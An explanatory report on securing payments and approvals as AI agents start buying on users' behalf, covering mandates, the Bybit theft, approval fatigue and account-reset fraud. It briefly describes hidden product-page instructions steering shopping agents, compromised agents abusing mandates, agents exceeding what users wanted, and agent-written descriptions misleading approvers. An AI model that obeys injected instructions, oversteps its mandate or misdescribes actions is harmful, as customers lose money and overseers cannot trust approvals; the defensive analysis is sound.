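Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Strong authentication seems to help most with cards. Card payments without it had twice the fraud rate of those with it within the EEA, and three times the rate when the shop's bank was outside the EEA.

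Banks may skip authentication for payments they consider low-risk, so unauthenticated payments should show less fraud if authentication has no effect. But unauthenticated payments also include some riskier kinds, such as telephone orders, so authentication may not explain the whole difference in fraud.

Among credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB explain that transfers between a customer's own accounts and transfers sent through secure corporate systems rarely attract fraud, and banks often skip authentication for them.

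Dynamic linking protects against criminals who alter a genuine payment order. In the second half of 2024, such alterations made up only about 1% of fraudulent credit transfers by value, perhaps partly because dynamic linking works. Other criminals manipulate the payer into making the transfer, as in the Fideuram fraud. This accounted for 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2024 as a whole, up from 65% in 2023. Total credit-transfer fraud also grew by 24%, so the amount taken through manipulation rose by about 40%, to roughly €1.85 billion.

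Customers bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost through fraudulent credit transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every authenticated payment as authorised, meaning that the customer legally consented to it. They point out that authentication does not automatically imply authorisation.

### Who signs what, and in what order

Strong authentication usually requires the customer to be present, but an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to drop in price may need to buy them while the customer is asleep. To do this, it needs a mandate, which is an approval given in advance that limits what the agent may do. Google announced a format for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Mastercard and Google introduced a closely related one, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026)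 describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised.

AP2's first version had separate mandates for intent, cart and payment, as *Agents of Commerce* explains. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

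Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) uses a similar chain of signatures. With a shop that supports AP2, a purchase could go as follows.

1. The customer's bank, or another card provider, signs a credential that links the customer to a key on their phone. It lasts about a year.
2. The agent drafts the limits. An app or wallet shows them to the customer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The phone's key signs the limits together with the agent's public key. This approval lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
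3. The agent chooses the goods. The shop writes out the order, including the price, and signs it.
4. The agent signs two records with its own key, one for the payment and one for the order. They last about five minutes.
5. The card network or provider checks the payment against the limits, and the shop checks the order. Under AP2, they return signed receipts.

The app or wallet that shows the limits in the second step must run predictable code, with no language model. A thief who copies the customer's signed limits can't use them without the agent's private key.

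A hash connects the two records from the fourth step. If O is the shop's signed order, the agent includes

h = SHA-256(O)

in both. The card network can then check the amount and the payee without seeing which shoes the customer bought. If the agent tries to use the payment for a different order, that order's hash won't match h.

The formats also hide from each recipient the limits that don't concern it. If the customer approves ten shops, the signed text contains a hash of each shop's details combined with a random value, instead of a readable list. The agent reveals the details and random value only for the shop it is using. That shop can check that it is on the list, but doesn't learn which other shops the customer approved.

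A shop or bank can later check who signed the limits, which agent signed the purchase, and whether the purchase was within the limits. The signatures don't show why the agent chose those shoes or whether the customer understood the limits.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* also allows a simpler arrangement in which the company that provides the agent shows the customer the limits, then signs them with its own key. The shop must then trust the company that the customer agreed. A dishonest company, or a thief with its signing key, could produce the same signature without the customer's agreement. For a large payment, requiring a signature from the customer's own key is safer.

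### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find her running shoes in women's size 9 for under $120 within a week. On 7 December she approves a mandate with these terms:

- one pair of running shoes, women's size 9
- from Shop A or Shop B
- a total of at most $119.99, paid with her usual card
- payment between 7 and 13 December

Software can check the shop, the total and the date, but in Verifiable Intent a product's name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context". Some purchases could therefore pass the checks even though the user doesn't want them.

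| What the agent tries to buy | Does the mandate permit it? |
|---|---|
| A suitable pair for $129 | No |
| A suitable pair for $115, plus $9 for delivery | No, although she might have agreed to it |
| A suitable pair for $119 from Shop A, while Shop B sells it for $80 | Yes |
| A pair in men's size 9 for $95 | Yes, if only the description mentions the size |
| A suitable pair that she can't return and that will arrive in six weeks | Yes |
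| A suitable pair, delivered to a stranger's address | Yes |
| A second pair from Shop B, an hour after the first | No, but the payment may still go through |

The second pair could get through because AP2 relies partly on the agent to obey the rules. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the recipient rejected its first attempt. If a compromised agent breaks this rule, the card provider and network may refuse the payment, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* does not require them to.

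AP2 can enforce the size if the mandate lists acceptable product codes, because one code can stand for a particular model, colour and size. But the customer must then choose the shoes before the agent starts shopping, or approve a list of codes the agent has chosen, which she probably can't read. A short list also makes the agent more likely to find nothing. If a request doesn't name a specific product, the shop can insist that she confirm the purchase.

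Developers can add other limits, for example on the delivery address or the right to return goods. A shop that doesn't recognise a limit must refuse the order, so a mandate with these limits may work in fewer shops until they all support them.

Software can misread even a simple price limit. AP2's documentation defines the limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If an agent writes 12000 to mean $120 and a bank's software reads it as dollars, the agent can spend a hundred times as much as the customer intended.

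The limits still give her useful protection. A shop could hide instructions on a product page to make agents choose its most expensive shoes. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. She might spend $119.99 on bad shoes, but a correctly enforced mandate would stop the agent from buying a $2,000 watch.

### Approving each payment or approving limits

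With direct approval, the customer sees the final order and signs it. This would prevent most of the unwanted purchases in the table if she read the order carefully, but people may not read what they approve. Reviewing each order also takes time, which adds up for a manager whose agent makes 200 payments a day.

The manager could instead spend ten minutes on Monday approving a mandate for the week. Suppose it allows payments of up to $2,000 each to 50 listed suppliers, capped at $100,000 a day in total. A compromised agent could then waste $500,000 by Friday, as much as the single transfer to Vendor X, without needing further approval. It couldn't send money to an unlisted account, but it could pay suppliers for goods nobody ordered. It would also pay a thief who had already got his own account onto the list.

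The daily total limits how much the agent can spend if it splits a large sum into small payments. The bank or card network has to track the total, because each supplier sees only the payments it receives.

A mandate also weakens the evidence that the approver was present. The signature shows that the manager was there on Monday, not when the agent paid on Friday. He approved a range of possible payments without seeing the one the agent made.

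Banks already accept some payments based on an earlier approval. The EBA and ECB's figures for each half of 2024 allow a rough comparison of these with other payments.

| Payment made without new authentication | Fraud rate by value | Average for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfer to a payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.004% | 0.001% for all credit transfers |
| Recurring credit transfer | 0.000% after rounding | 0.001% for all credit transfers |
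| Remote card payment to a trusted payee | 0.02–0.03% | 0.091% for all remote card payments |
| Recurring remote card payment | 0.13–0.14% | 0.091% for all remote card payments |
| Remote card payment started by a merchant under an earlier mandate | 0.12–0.15% | 0.091% for all remote card payments |

Approval in advance is not consistently associated with more fraud. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher than average for trusted payees and lower for recurring payments, while for cards the reverse was true. These figures don't cover payments where an AI agent chooses the shop and the price, so they can't predict how much fraud agents' mandates will attract.

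A company can combine the two methods by using mandates for routine payments and requiring a signature for each large or unusual one. Verifiable Intent supports both. When the customer approves a final order directly, the approval is valid for about 15 minutes and the agent only passes it on.

### Expiry and cancellation

AP2 recommends setting the earliest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the job. One of its sample mandates for shoes lasts an hour, but a mandate for a week-long search has to last the whole week. During that time the customer might buy a pair herself, or learn that someone has taken over the agent.

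Her signature remains valid even if she changes her mind. AP2's main specification and its authorisation model cover expiry but set out no procedure for cancelling an open mandate early. She can tell the agent to delete the mandate, but a compromised agent could keep a copy. A more reliable method would be for her card provider to refuse any payment signed with that agent's key. The provider would need to keep a list of cancelled keys or mandates and check it before every payment. Without such a list, she may have to block the card.

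### Disputes and liability

In a dispute, an investigator can combine the two mandates and their receipts, recompute the hash of the shop's order, and check each signature and limit. AP2 and Mastercard specify this evidence but leave the dispute process to others. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, AP2's first version included an illustrative table of who might be liable, with separate entries for wrong purchases the user had approved and wrong purchases the user had not approved.

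If the agent bought the men's shoes, the records would show that the shop sent what it had listed and that the payment was within the limits. The customer's best evidence would be the words "women's size 9" in the mandate, which would suggest that the agent's provider was at fault. But the agent drafted that mandate, and if it had left out the size and she hadn't noticed, her signature would count against her. Banks could also argue that she had authorised every purchase within the limits, even those someone had manipulated the agent into making.

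It is unclear how an open mandate fits with dynamic linking, because "at most $119.99 from Shop A or Shop B" specifies neither an exact amount nor a single payee. Mastercard's draft refers to the European rules only for information and does not claim to comply with them. AP2 allows a bank, card provider or shop to ask the customer to authenticate again before a payment goes through. This might satisfy the European rules, but the agent would then have to wait for the customer after all.

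### What is in use

Dynamic linking is already law, but the standards for agents are much less mature. W3C reported that Secure Payment Confirmation worked in Chrome and Edge by 2023. In July 2026 it was still a draft, and W3C requires two independent implementations before it can advance. Chrome and Edge share a browser engine, so they probably don't count as two.

AP2 has a published specification and sample code, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance are continuing its development. It started with cards and similar payments, and bank transfers are still on its roadmap, so it isn't yet a ready-made way for an agent to send $500,000 from a company's bank account. Under Google's shopping protocol, UCP, a shop and an agent that agree to use AP2 can't switch back to an unprotected checkout during that session, but this doesn't protect shops that have never adopted AP2.

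Verifiable Intent is a version 0.1 draft with a working reference program. In March 2026, Fourez promised to build it into Mastercard's Agent Pay service "in the coming months". ATXP's *Verifiable Intent*, a blog post by a vendor in this market, reports that Santander completed a live payment by an AI agent on Mastercard's network that same month, with a verifiable record of the user's authorisation. Agent Pay had not yet integrated the draft, so that payment may not have used the published format. Neither Mastercard's draft nor AP2's documentation reports how many payments agents have made under mandates, or how many of those payments customers have disputed.

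## Bybit, 2025: real people sign the wrong transaction

A signed mandate or payment is only useful if the signer saw what it contained. On 21 February 2025, three executives of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, used their own keys to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two company accounts. The transaction instead gave control of one account to thieves, who took about $1.5 billion without using a synthetic voice or face.

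Bybit (2025) disclosed the theft the same day. It blamed an attack that "masked the signing interface" and put the loss at more than 400,000 units of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and a related token. Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, approved the transfer from his home in Singapore. Two other executives also had to sign, so that nobody could move the money alone. About 30 minutes later, the finance chief called Zhou to say that all the ether was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. Bybit got back a much smaller share of its money than Fideuram, which recovered more than half. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an estimate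 that investigators recovered or froze $40 million, less than 3% of the total.

### What the executives signed

Exchanges keep much of their currency in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline, and top up an internet-connected hot wallet when customers want to withdraw. Bybit's cold wallet was a smart contract, a program on the Ethereum network that holds currency and releases it when enough authorised people sign. A company called Safe supplied the program and the web page where the signers reviewed each transaction.

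The thieves broke into Safe by taking over a developer's laptop and hijacking its logged-in sessions on Safe's cloud servers, according to an investigation by Safe and the security firm Mandiant (The Hacker News, *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). A separate investigation by the firm Sygnia also traced the malicious code to Safe and found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

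*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the altered web page did. The page worked normally for Safe's other customers. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the cold wallet, it took four steps.

1. It saved a copy of the transaction that the signer had reviewed.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
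3. The signer approved, and the device signed the substitute.
4. The page put the saved copy back, with the new signature attached, so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

| Part of the transaction | What Bybit intended | What the executives signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract the thieves had created three days earlier |
| Amount | The ether for the hot wallet | 0 |
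| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Attached instruction | None | A function named "transfer" |

An ordinary call runs another program on that program's own stored data, whereas a delegatecall runs it on the wallet's data. Although the function was named "transfer", it only overwrote the entry that determines which program controls the wallet. The thieves' replacement program then let them empty the wallet. The three signatures passed the network's check because the executives' keys had signed this transaction.

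The right people were therefore present and had their own keys, but they didn't understand this exact action or approve it in any meaningful sense. A signature exposes only changes made after signing, and the transaction was changed before they signed.

### Three signers, one web page

Requiring three signatures protects a company against one dishonest executive or one stolen key. It does much less against a false display that all three signers use. Suppose an attacker submits a fraudulent transaction to n signers, and each independently misses it with probability m when the screen shows it truthfully. If q is the probability that the attacker controls the screen they share, then

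chance that nobody objects = q + (1 − q)mⁿ

With m at 10% and q at 1%, a single signer would let the fraud through 10.9% of the time, and three signers 1.1%. Ten signers would still let it through 1.0% of the time, because extra signers don't reduce q. At Bybit the thieves already controlled the shared web page, so having more people look at it would have made no difference.

The executives signed on hardware wallets, small devices that hold the key and have their own screens, which gave them another source of information. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou, who signed last, said afterwards that he hadn't checked the transaction data on his device. An analyst quoted by Communications of the ACM says the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on their devices.

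Bybit's signers might have missed the change even if they had checked the transaction. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and altered transactions would look in a wallet that displays each field, and found them easy to confuse because much of the data was an unreadable string of characters. The clearest clue was the operation code, which showed that the altered transaction was a delegatecall, but Bybit had deliberately made a similar one that January.

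Signers using separate computers can also be deceived together. In October 2024, thieves stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, by infecting several developers' computers. According to CertiK, the thieves posed as a former contractor and sent a file containing malware. Each developer then saw a legitimate transaction on screen while their hardware wallet received a malicious one.

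The signatures at Bybit didn't match the transaction shown to the later signers, so a computer could have detected the problem without anyone reading the data. Rivas and colleagues concluded that Safe's server must have accepted this mismatch and confirmed that it no longer does.

They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. It would need to be able to block a transaction, because the thieves collected the three signatures and submitted the transaction to the network themselves. One solution is to give the service one of the required keys and program it to sign only transfers to the hot wallet. It would have to read the data that the key signs, not Safe's version of it.

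### What you see is what you sign

*Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), an Ethereum Foundation announcement, gives the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign". Bybit's signers needed a display that was both accurate and readable, because the web page they could easily read was false and their devices showed the real transaction in a form that was hard to read.

A trusted display is a screen that shows what is being signed and that the requester's software cannot alter. A hardware wallet has one, but an ordinary YubiKey does not. For a payment prepared on a laptop, the manager's phone can serve the same purpose if it gets the details directly from the bank, since malware on the laptop can't change what the phone shows. This fails if the attacker also controls the phone.

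The Ethereum Foundation and several wallet makers launched a standard for transaction summaries in May 2026 to make such screens readable. The developers of a smart contract write a descriptor, a file that explains what each of the contract's functions does. Independent reviewers can vouch for the descriptor with a digital signature, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The wallet can then show, for example, "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" instead of a string of code.

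These summaries take work to maintain because developers have to update the descriptor whenever they change the contract, and a wrong descriptor can mislead people. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, counted 346 descriptors for 44 projects on 7 May 2026, a small fraction of the contracts in active use. It also points out that the summaries would have helped at Bybit only on the hardware wallets' own screens, because the thieves could have falsified a summary on the web page too. The thieves could also have written a misleading descriptor for their own contract, so a device should treat an unreviewed contract as a reason to stop.

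Signers can also decode the raw transaction independently, using software from a different supplier to check what it will do. CertiK recommends running this software on a second device and comparing its result with the hardware wallet's screen. Some teams also simulate transactions before signing, but at Radiant the simulation showed nothing wrong. Four Pillars warns that an attacker can change the conditions between the simulation and the real transaction.

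A company can also make its transactions simpler. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit should have used a contract that could only send currency. Nobody could then have tricked the executives into replacing the wallet's program, and the devices could have shown the recipient and the amount in plain terms. The company would lose some flexibility. Similarly, if an AI agent's payment requests can contain only a payee, an account and an amount, it is much easier to show a person accurately what they are approving than if the agent can write any command.

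### Approving by habit

People also have to read the display. The best measurements of how people handle approval requests come from coding agents, which may ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

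A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. To measure attention, someone has to insert dangerous requests and count how often people refuse them.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which the software replaced the text of one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

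Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated reviewer the default, so it had a reason to welcome them. The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Their rate of attention at work could be higher or lower, but it would have to be several times higher for a company to rely on it.

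At the testers' average rate, at least one of three independent approvers would catch a dangerous request only about 36% of the time, and at the 5% rate, about 14%. If Bybit's executives had come to regard these transfers as routine, requiring three signatures might therefore have given limited protection, even with three separate displays.

Users' own accounts fit this picture. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. NIST saw the same habit in users approving login requests.

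Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

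Many of the requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes one that shows only the command to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. As with the data on Bybit's hardware wallets, the text is accurate, but the approver can't tell from it what will happen.

### Who writes the description

An agent's description of an action may mislead the person who has to approve it. Software that the agent cannot change should therefore write the description from the action itself. For the $500,000 transfer to Vendor X, the bank would show the payee, account and amount from the order it is about to carry out. It could add facts from its own records, for example that the company has never paid this account before. The agent's explanation can still appear in a separate box labeled as the agent's.

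*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this design with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful actions when the agent wrote the descriptions, and 98% when trusted software wrote them from the action. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

The study tested language models rather than people, so it doesn't show how boredom affects human approvers after many requests. It does show that an attentive approver can fail simply because the description is wrong. Anthropic follows a similar principle in its automated reviewer, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

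### Fewer requests

The obvious way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. A sandbox allows this by letting an agent work freely in a restricted environment where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. A similar cut would leave a manager who gets 200 payment requests a day with 32, so he could spend about six times as long on each without spending more time overall. But a sandbox protects only as well as it is configured, and a real payment has to take effect outside it.

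Fewer requests alone may not be enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which may mean that people pay more attention to larger decisions. This is weak evidence of better safety, because a user may reject a plan for being a clumsy way to write the program, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans users catch.

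Permission given in advance, such as a payment mandate, also cuts the number of requests, but it has to be narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers limited permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with the ordinary one, where "Always Allow" permitted every use of a tool. Even a narrow permission can become unsuitable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

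An automated reviewer can take over most of the remaining decisions. Anthropic reports that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, usually because the reviewer mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For large payments, it makes sense to have an automated reviewer block bad requests before they reach the manager, and still require the manager's approval for the rest.

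### Delays and typed confirmation

A delay between approval and execution gives someone time to discover a mistake. Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, had no such delay when thieves stole from it. Any two of the five members of its security council could approve administrative changes, which took effect immediately. According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the thieves got two members to sign misleading requests in advance, using a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. They had the first signatures by 23 March 2026. A change in the council's membership made these useless four days later, but the thieves had obtained new ones by 30 March.

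On 1 April they submitted the signed transactions, took over the platform and drained about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic found the pattern consistent with earlier North Korean thefts. The members' signatures were genuine but days old. A short expiry would have forced the thieves to use each signature quickly. A delay before the change took effect would have given Drift time to block it.

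A delay works only if someone examines the pending action and can cancel it. Bybit's staff noticed the theft because the ether was gone. During a one-day delay, the web page would probably have kept showing a routine transfer, and only someone who decoded the real transaction would have had a reason to cancel it. A delay is a moderate burden for rare changes, such as replacing the program that controls a wallet. It is a greater burden for routine transfers, because an exchange that must wait a day for money from its cold wallet has to keep more in its hot wallet, where it is easier to steal.

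Typed confirmation prevents reflexive clicks by making the approver enter something, such as the amount or account number. But if the approval screen shows a thief's account number, a manager who copies from it will enter the thief's number. He should type the number from a supplier contract that the company already holds, and the bank should compare it with the payment order. Anthropic's testers only had to accept or refuse, so their results don't show how many more of the dangerous commands they would have caught by typing. At 15 seconds per payment, typing would be a minor nuisance for five large payments a day, but 200 payments would take 50 minutes, and the manager would probably start pasting the numbers.

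### A second approver with different information

As at Fideuram, a second approver helps most when he can discover something the first could not. For the transfer to Vendor X, the first manager might check the invoice against the order. The second would use a different device, look up the supplier's account in the signed contract and call the supplier on the number given there. He should decide before he learns what the first manager decided, because he may otherwise assume that a colleague has already done the checking.

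At Bybit, a second approver of this kind would have used another supplier's software to decode the data on the hardware wallet, without opening Safe's page. The transfer should have moved a large sum to the known address of Bybit's hot wallet, but the destination was a different address and the amount was zero. That was enough to refuse it, even without understanding the delegatecall.

This remedy takes the most time. At ten minutes per payment, the second approver would spend 50 minutes a day on five large payments, or more than 33 hours on all 200. A company can use it only for the few actions that could do serious damage, and has to let software compare the account numbers for the rest.

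## Account resets at Marks & Spencer and Clorox: how keys are issued and replaced

A company that requires two approvers, separate screens and a signature on every payment still depends on whoever registers the approvers' keys. Suppose a thief rings the help desk, says he is the manager and has lost his YubiKey on a trip, and persuades the staff to register a replacement. The replacement is a genuine YubiKey he bought in a shop, so it passes ordinary attestation. He can now sign the $500,000 transfer to Vendor X, and the bank will accept the signature as valid. The company could block this key by using enterprise attestation to accept only keys it had issued, but the thief could then ask the help desk to post him one.

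### The calls to Clorox's help desk

On 11 August 2023, criminals got into the network of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, after calling its help desk. The IT contractor Cognizant had run the desk for over a decade. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025, and its complaint is the main public account of the calls.

According to SecurityWeek, Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset passwords for Okta, a login service, and helped the caller reset the second login factor for both Okta and Microsoft without checking who was calling. A second factor offers little protection if one phone call can replace both it and the password. In a transcript quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide one. TechInformed reports that the help desk later reset the credentials of someone in Clorox's IT security team, which gave the attacker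 wider access.

Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says it had given the help desk. Staff were supposed to send callers to a self-service tool called MyID. If it wasn't available, they had to ask for the caller's MyID user name and their manager's name. After the reset, they had to email the employee and the manager.

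Following this procedure might have stopped the caller, but it wouldn't have stopped someone well prepared. Many people list their employer and job title online, so a manager's name is often easy to work out, and user names tend to follow a pattern. The emails would have gone out only after the reset, and an intruder who controlled the employee's account could have deleted the employee's copy. The manager's copy might still have exposed the intrusion early.

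Cognizant denies responsibility and says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. Clorox is seeking $49 million in direct damages and $380 million in total. Both figures come from Clorox, the plaintiff. The Record reports that Clorox has recovered $100 million from insurers.

### The impersonation at Marks & Spencer

Less is public about how attackers entered the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025. The company noticed them two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in July that they had used "sophisticated impersonation", according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than just turning up and asking for a new password. He also said a third party was involved, but did not name it.

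Norman didn't mention a help desk or say whether the impersonation took place by phone. His remark about passwords suggests an account reset, but the evidence for a reset is weaker than in the Clorox case.

M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million, before insurance payments and other savings. Much of the damage came from M&S shutting down its own systems to contain the intruders. While its website was not taking orders, the company lost roughly £10 million of profit a week.

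Norman pointed out that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems, including contractors, and that an attacker has to be lucky with only one of them. Even if a help desk caught 99 out of 100 impostors, an attacker who tried a different employee's account on each call would have about a 50% chance of getting through within 69 calls. The staff might notice so many suspicious calls, but only if they recorded and compared failed attempts.

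### What a cloned voice adds

Nobody has publicly reported a voice clone in either case. Clorox's attackers would hardly have needed one if, as the company says, the staff asked no questions. A contractor's agent who answers calls from thousands of employees also wouldn't know what any of them sound like.

A voice clone is more useful to a criminal when someone would notice the wrong voice, for example in a small company where the IT staff know everyone. At a large company, it can also help one caller pose as a woman in the morning and a man in the afternoon, each with a suitable accent, or ring an employee's manager in the employee's voice. If companies respond to cases like Clorox by asking someone who knows the employee to listen to the caller, they will give criminals a reason to start using clones.

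### Five ways to replace a lost key

An employee who registered two keys at the start and kept one in a safe can log in with the spare and cancel the lost one without calling the help desk. Nobody has to judge a voice, a face or a story, so impersonation doesn't help a fraudster. The company pays for an extra device per person, and the employee has to remember to register it with every service. A thief could also steal the spare. Some people will lose both keys, so the company still needs another procedure for them, and a fraudster can claim to be one of them.

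The company can instead ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, which is a much stronger check than asking the caller for the manager's name. The help desk contacts the manager through the staff directory. The manager speaks to the employee in person or calls them back, then approves the reset with his own key. This takes two people a few minutes and stops a caller who has only collected personal details. But a manager who skips the call-back may be fooled by a cloned voice, especially if the fraudster has already phoned him in the employee's voice to say that a request is coming. Senior executives may have no manager, so the company has to choose an approver for them in advance.

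An in-person visit is much harder for a fraudster. He has to turn up at an office with a forged document or a strong resemblance to the employee, and he risks arrest each time he tries. Better voice and face software doesn't help him there. But visits also require travel and cause delay, and how much depends on where people work. M&S has about 1,000 sites where a colleague could check an employee and hand over a key, but some of its contractors may be in India. The company accepted similar drawbacks after the attack, when it at first let people work on its systems only from inside a data centre. Norman said this made the recovery slower than if contractors had worked from around the world.

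A selfie check is far more convenient, because an employee can complete it in a minute from a hotel room at midnight. It stops a caller who knows the employee's details but has no usable picture. A fraudster with an altered picture may get through, as one did 47 times at ABN AMRO. Results for liveness products vary widely.

With a waiting period, the company tells the employee's manager about the request for a new key, sends a notice to every phone and address already on file, and waits, perhaps for three days, before the key works. This doesn't test identity, but even a perfect impersonation fails if the real employee sees the notice and objects. Fraudsters can respond by choosing a holiday weekend or intercepting the notices. The delay may also leave a genuine employee unable to work for three days. The company can limit the disruption by restoring email immediately and delaying only the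 authority to approve large payments.

### Falling back on a face or voice

An attacker can try to misuse the manager's key or get a replacement issued to himself. Suppose he has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the key but a 2% chance of passing the selfie check for a replacement. He will try the selfie check, and a better key won't reduce his chance of success.

The company adopted the key to make copies of the manager's face and voice useless to a fraudster, but they become useful again if a face or voice is enough to register a new key. The fraudster would also have to fool the company only once, because a key registered in the manager's name lets him sign every later payment without showing a face. If the company checked a selfie for every payment, he would have to fool it each time.

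Issuing a first key has the same problem. A new remote employee has no old key to sign with, and no colleague has met him. If the company posts him a key after a video interview and a selfie, his later signatures are only as reliable as those two checks.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) recommends that standards bodies reconsider how far to trust selfie checks unsupported by other evidence. It notes that NIST's guidance at the time suggested asking applicants on video to move their heads or raise their eyes, which AI can increasingly imitate.

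### Proving that someone is a person

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer would have to give a person at most one credential, with an expiry date or regular checks to limit theft and transfer. The holder would have to appear under a different pseudonym on each website, so that websites and issuers could not link the person's activities even if they shared their records.

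The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. An issuer would therefore require some evidence from the physical world, though not necessarily a biometric. For example, a state could give a credential to everyone with a tax number.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, issues a similar credential called World ID. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people have signed up.

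1. The person visits an Orb, a spherical device that photographs the face and irises.
2. The Orb turns the iris picture into a code, which World uses to check that the person hasn't enrolled before.
3. The person receives a World ID. A signed copy of the face picture stays on their phone.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the website that the person holds a valid World ID without revealing which one.

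To stop one person from opening several accounts, the website also receives a number called a nullifier. In an older version of the system, described in World DAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, it is

n = H(k, c)

where H is a hash function, k is the person's private key and c identifies the website and the action. If the same person signs up twice, n is the same and the website can refuse the second account. Another website has a different c, so the two can't match their records. The version World released in April 2026 uses nullifiers that work only once.

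People can also get a weaker World ID with a selfie or a government document, and each website decides which level to accept. A website that accepts the selfie level is again relying on a remote face check.

### Linking an agent to a human

In 2026 World released AgentKit, a set of tools that let AI agents show that they act for a verified person. The person records the agent's digital wallet in a public registry. A website can then give that person a fixed allowance shared by all their agents, according to Alexa Blockchain. Otherwise, someone running 1,000 agents could collect 1,000 free allowances. The search company Exa, for example, offers verified agents 100 free requests a month.

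A delegated World ID shows only that some unique human has linked the AI agent to their ID. That person may have done so weeks ago and know nothing about the payment the agent is making now. The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce* reports that an executive at World's developer compared this delegation to granting a power of attorney, but a power of attorney names the person who grants it and normally sets out what the other party may do.

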